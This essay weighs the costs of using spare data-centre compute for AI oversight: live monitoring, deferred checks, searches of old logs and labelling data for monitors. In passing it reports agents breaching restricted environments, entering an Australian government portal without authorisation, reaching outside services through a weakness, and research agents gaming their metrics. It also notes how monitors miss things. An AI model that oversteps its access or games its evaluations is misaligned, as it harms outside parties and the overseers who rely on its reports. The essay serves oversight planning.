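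Power use understates the daily swing in demand, because a processor that answers live requests draws a lot of power even when few requests arrive. Alibaba kept nearly every processor assigned to some job, so much of its spare capacity was probably in short gaps on processors that already had work.

*Valve* (2026) describes a system that fills such gaps with offline inference, which handles requests whose results aren't needed immediately. The system interrupts this work when live requests need the processor. On clusters with 8,045 processors, offline inference ran for an average of 34.6% of the time over one week and did the work of 2,170 processors dedicated to it. A company could run reviewer models in those gaps, but they would displace whatever offline work already runs there.

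Companies also hold capacity in reserve for sudden peaks. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) predicts that data centres serving live requests will run at fairly low average utilisation, because users would otherwise get slower service at busy moments. Its simulated small data centre handled about 300 million prompts a day at 20% average utilisation and 1.42 billion at 80%. An overnight review could use some of that reserve if it released the processors within seconds when demand rose.

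Paused training is the third source. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It also stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days before resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Pauses like these might free many processors.

Idle processors may not stay free for long. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should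 keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

A company can still give safety work priority for compute during a pause. Most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning that OpenAI ran between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments before other work.

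### What the capacity could earn instead

Idle capacity costs whatever the company gives up by not using it for something else. VentureBeat describes a service from the start-up FriendliAI that runs paid inference on a data-centre operator's unused processors and shares the revenue. FriendliAI says it returns processors within seconds when the operator needs them back. Operators can also rent out spare processors directly.

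An AI developer can sell idle capacity as batch inference, which costs customers less because they agree to wait. When OpenAI introduced its batch service in 2024, it charged half the normal price for results within 24 hours. The developer could also give the capacity to its own researchers. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay.

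Suppose night-time compute is worth half as much as daytime compute. The original $0.20 check then costs $0.10 at night, but false alarms still add $0.20 a session, so the total falls only from $0.40 to $0.30.

A discount matters more for checks that use a lot of compute. In the earlier comparison of three reviewers, the most expensive reviewer cost $4 more in compute than the middle one and prevented $1 more of expected loss. The most expensive reviewer would be worth using at night only if compute cost less than a quarter of its normal price. This assumes that a late check prevents as much loss as a prompt one, which is often false.

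### Checks are most needed when capacity is scarcest

The compute needed for monitoring rises and falls with the amount of activity to monitor. Suppose a company's processors can do 100 units of work an hour. Products and research use 95 units an hour for twelve hours of the day and 50 for the other twelve, and monitoring overhead is 20%.

| Units an hour | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Products and research | 95 | 50 |
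| Monitoring | 19 | 10 |
| Total demand | 114 | 60 |
| Total if 14 units of daytime monitoring wait | 100 | 74 |

Daytime demand is 14 units above capacity. A manager who looked only at daily totals would miss this, because average demand is 87 units, which is below capacity. If the company defers 14 of the 19 units of daytime monitoring, everything fits on the hardware, but the deferred checks come up to twelve hours late.

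The company could clear the backlog in just over four hours by using all 40 spare units at night, but the average deferred check would still be about eight hours late. A twelve-hour delay would have left time to stop the July attack on Hugging Face, but it is far too long to stop an agent from deleting a database.

With the original base rate and recall, waiting until night to save $0.10 per check is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than $20,000 to the loss from a harmful session. A company might accept the delay for an agent that drafts documents, but probably not for one that changes live servers.

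The company could postpone some of the work instead of the checks on it. If it moves 11.7 units of daytime work to the night, the remaining 83.3 units and their 16.7 units of monitoring fit exactly. The night-time total is 74 units either way, but moving the work allows every check to run on time.

This works only if about 12% of daytime work can wait. Li found that low-priority jobs accounted for roughly 20% of the power used by Alibaba's jobs, so some companies may have enough. In the clusters where Li measured this, pausing low-priority work could save an average of 3.5 megawatts, but the saving a company could count on 95% of the time was 2.5 megawatts for one hour and just under 2 for a whole day. A company that plans around the average will sometimes have too little work to postpone.

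Using less monitoring compute during the day would also help. The five spare daytime units are enough for an overhead of about 5.3%. The company could use probes and a small reviewer model during the day to decide which sessions need immediate attention, and leave the slower readings for the night. Those readings would come too late to stop anything quick that the daytime monitors missed.

### Work that can wait

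Oversight tasks differ in how much they lose from a delay.

| Task | How long it can wait | What the result is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking checks | Seconds | Stopping an action before it takes effect |
| Alerts about running agents | Minutes or hours | Limiting harm that is still happening |
| Second opinions on unflagged sessions | Days | Finding out what the first monitor misses |
| Reading old transcripts with a better monitor | Weeks | Finding past harm and warning those affected |
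| Replaying past incidents | Until the next change to the monitor | Testing whether the new version would have caught them |
| Labelling examples | Weeks or months | Training cheaper monitors |

In the day-and-night example, 26 units an hour remain at night after the company finishes its regular monitoring. With those units, a reviewer that uses 30% as much compute as the inference it reads could give a second opinion on about 60% of the whole day's work. Few companies would want that much, because the random 5% sample described earlier already gives a reasonable estimate of common misses, although rare misses require more reading.

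Replays are also easy to schedule. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, and its new monitoring system caught considerably more of those actions than before. A company could do this overnight whenever it changes a monitor, as programmers rerun old tests after changing a program. A good result shows that the new monitor catches known failures, but the monitor may still miss others.

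### Searching through months of old activity

A better monitor can also find harm in transcripts that nobody has examined properly. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity is the largest known example. El Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* reports that the company is searching its logs month by month for cases where models reached or changed websites, or handled passwords and other credentials.

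The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to use more compute for the review as the process improves. The review already costs $500,000 or more a day, enough to pay for the daily agent use of roughly 830 OpenAI researchers at the median rate, so even a company of OpenAI's size has to give up something to run such a review.

If the review lasts 100 days at that price, it will cost $50 million, or about $1 for each gigabyte in the 50 petabytes of data. A gigabyte of English text contains around 170 million words, far more than a capable reviewer model could read for a dollar. OpenAI presumably uses simple searches to discard most of the data and runs its better models only on the rest. Like any cascade, the review may therefore miss anything that the searches don't flag.

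Reviewing past activity has found things that earlier monitoring missed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government medical portal without authorisation. It opened some private files, although Australian authorities said it reached no individual personal data. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, and faster processors probably wouldn't have shortened that delay much.

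Old transcripts also become more useful when someone identifies a new warning sign. The agent in the Australian case tried another route after the site had denied it access. Arora, the cybersecurity researcher, told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat that sequence as a warning. A company that adopts this rule today can also apply it to last month's work if it kept the transcripts. If it deletes them after 30 days, it has to find idle compute for the search before then.

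### Expensive labels for cheap monitors

Labelling data is perhaps the best use of idle compute, because the company has to label the data only once and can then use the resulting monitor millions of times. *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, proposes using compute this way to improve monitoring. Apollo hopes eventually to learn how to spend $10 million to $100 million on building extremely good monitors for coding agents.

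Training a good monitor requires accurate labels, which seem to require a good monitor to produce. Apollo can get around this in two ways. It can give the labelling model information that the deployed monitor won't have, such as the strategy an agent used to hide its sabotage. It can also use far more compute on each label, for example by running many monitors on the same transcript or checking the agent's claims with tools.

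Apollo takes real transcripts from coding agents and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types. Some types are based on real incidents and others on theoretical worries such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The labelling models then score the altered transcripts, and Apollo uses the scores to train and compare monitors. For some failures, a program can check the label. For instance, if researchers give an agent a secret second task, the program can test whether the agent completed it.

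Suppose a careful label costs $20, a hundred times as much as the original check, and a company buys 50,000 of them for $1 million. If the trained monitor reads a million sessions a day for a year, the labels add less than $0.003 to the cost of each session. In the original example, one extra percentage point of recall was worth $0.10 a session, so the labels could pay for themselves with a very small improvement. Spending $100 million would add about $0.27 a session, and recall would have to rise by nearly three points to cover it.

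Paying half price would save $500,000 on the $1 million batch of labels, but the labels would be worth buying at full price too. Companies should therefore not delay this work to wait for idle compute.

Extra compute doesn't guarantee better monitors, however. Apollo Research reports that combining the scores of several monitors and training monitors on labelled data both clearly improve results. More elaborate methods, such as having two monitors argue in front of a third, have not yet beaten simple combinations. A monitor may also learn to recognise the way Apollo inserts failures rather than the failures themselves, and so do worse on real ones.

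Apollo would like thousands of AI agents to carry out most of this research continuously. That would use any amount of idle compute, but Apollo's current agents sometimes work for more than ten hours and produce nothing useful. They also regularly game the metrics Apollo uses to judge them. People still have to check much of the work.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument for giving idle compute to oversight has four premises:

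- Some capacity is spare.
- Oversight is the best use of it.
- People can act on the results.
- The extra checks find things that the company didn't already know.

AI developers may deny that they have any spare capacity, since a company short of compute can find a use for every hour of processor time. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Brockman thinks OpenAI won't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and AI that solves hard problems.

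Even when computing power is short over the whole year, some hours can be worth less than others. Processors that customers would pay full price for at 5 p.m. may earn half as much at 4 a.m. The argument for using idle compute for oversight works as long as some hours are cheaper than others and the company counts the revenue it gives up by using them. If it treats those hours as free, it will run checks that are worth less than the work they displace.

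It is harder to settle whether oversight is the best use of idle compute. Some people would use it for alignment research instead. thezvi sees monitoring as a second line of defence for when alignment fails, and quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks only aligning the models will work in the end. If they are right, an hour of compute spent on alignment research could prevent more harm than an hour spent reading transcripts.

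Short periods of idle capacity tend to suit oversight better than alignment experiments. An experiment may need a researcher to design it and a block of processors for several days, whereas a reviewer model can start on a stack of transcripts whenever a processor is free and stop when a live request arrives. A company could therefore use short gaps for oversight and still devote more of its total compute to alignment. Oversight can also help alignment researchers by giving them transcripts of real misbehaviour to study.

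Paying customers are stronger competition for idle compute, because their money is certain, while the harm that monitoring prevents is uncertain and often falls on people outside the company. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Not all of them were harmed, but the notices show how many outsiders can have a stake in a developer's monitoring.

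The premise about people is the most likely to fail. Suppose a company uses free compute to read 100,000 extra sessions overnight, with a 1% false-positive rate. Its staff would then have about 1,000 false alarms to clear, which would cost $20,000 at $20 each.

The company could instead use some of the idle compute to investigate the alarms. If an agent costs $5 a case and clears 95% of false alarms, running it costs $5,000 and human review of the remaining 50 costs $1,000. The total falls from $20,000 to $6,000, but the saving is only worthwhile if the agent doesn't also dismiss real problems. The company can test this by having people read a random sample of the cases the agent dismisses.

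Quick detection doesn't always lead to quick action. OpenAI's monitors quickly caught the September escape from a sealed training environment, but Mediafax reports that OpenAI didn't stop the run for about two and a half hours. The company has since revised its procedures, which should improve its response more than extra readings of the same transcript would.

More checking may only repeat what the company already knows. A reviewer that missed a harm because it misunderstood the task will often miss that harm again.

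OpenAI's experience suggests that extra checks can find new problems when they use a different method or cover activity that nobody had read. After the September incident, the company found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same weakness, and its monitors had rated some of them as less serious than it expected. Some reviews had assumed that an agent had failed to get out if it didn't obtain the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached the outside service. Correcting that assumption and searching the old logs again is a good use of idle compute, as was the search that found the Australian case.

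These discoveries don't show that reading well-monitored work a third or fourth time would find much. A company can test this by running a new monitor on a random sample of old sessions. If the monitor would detect a certain kind of harm and finds no missed cases of it in 30,000 sessions, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 old sessions contain one. At the night-time price of $0.10 a session, the test costs $3,000 in compute. The company can then decide whether the remaining risk justifies reading millions more.

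### Leftover capacity or a guaranteed share

A company can run oversight on whatever computing capacity other work leaves over, or it can guarantee oversight a certain amount. Leftover capacity costs less, but the company has the least of it when it is busy, which is also when its agents do the most. Leftover capacity can also disappear for months if the company decides to compete harder on products.

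*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees. The report concerns research in general, not monitoring, but oversight that relies on leftover compute could easily lose it in the same way.

A guarantee is only useful if the company keeps it. In July 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research over the next four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with it, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for processors. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work,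 also says the allocation never fully materialised, but this is weaker evidence than the accounts from Fortune's sources.

OpenAI based its promise on the compute it had secured by July 2023. That is a fixed amount, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. For comparison, Li estimates that the power use of Alibaba's fleet grew by 39% between the first and last weeks of a six-month period. A budget fixed at 20% of the fleet's power use at the start would have been about 14% at the end.

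In August 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research. thezvi, who quotes the remark, takes the new spending as a sign that the company is serious about the problem. But Altman didn't say how much compute was shifted or which work lost it, so nobody outside the company can check how large the shift was or whether it lasts.

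OpenAI's estimate of 20% monitoring overhead, published the same month, differs from the 2023 promise, though the two are easily confused. The estimate is a share of monitored inference only, and the compute is for monitoring rather than alignment research.

A guarantee can also leave computing power idle, because monitoring doesn't always need the full amount. In the day-and-night example, a guarantee of 16.7 units would cover prompt checks on 83.3 units of daytime work. At night, after the company has moved some work there, monitoring needs only about 12.3 units. Researchers or batch customers could borrow the other 4.4 units if they returned them within seconds. FriendliAI's service already offers data-centre operators this sort of priority over borrowed processors, and a developer could give its monitors the same priority.

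For checks that can't wait, a company can require that no agent starts work unless there is enough capacity to monitor it. The compute for monitoring then grows with the work, so the company may not need to choose a percentage. A team that wants to run more agents has to find the compute to check them. OpenAI's monitoring requirement for its more capable models comes close to this rule.

The strict version of this rule stops agents whenever their monitors fail. roon asks whether people will accept that on every system. If monitors are unavailable for 0.1% of the year, agents lose just under nine hours, which seems acceptable for work that could do serious damage. Many short interruptions could waste more time than one long one, because an agent may need time to recover from each. The company could let low-risk work continue and check its transcripts when the monitors return.

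This rule protects only live checks. Second opinions, reviews of old transcripts and labelling would still depend on leftover capacity. The company could guarantee them a monthly minimum, which the oversight team could use at any hour. In the example, 312 unit-hours remain each day after all regular monitoring, so a minimum averaging 100 a day would use about a third of them. If busy nights left the minimum unmet at the end of the month, the company would have to make up the difference with daytime capacity.
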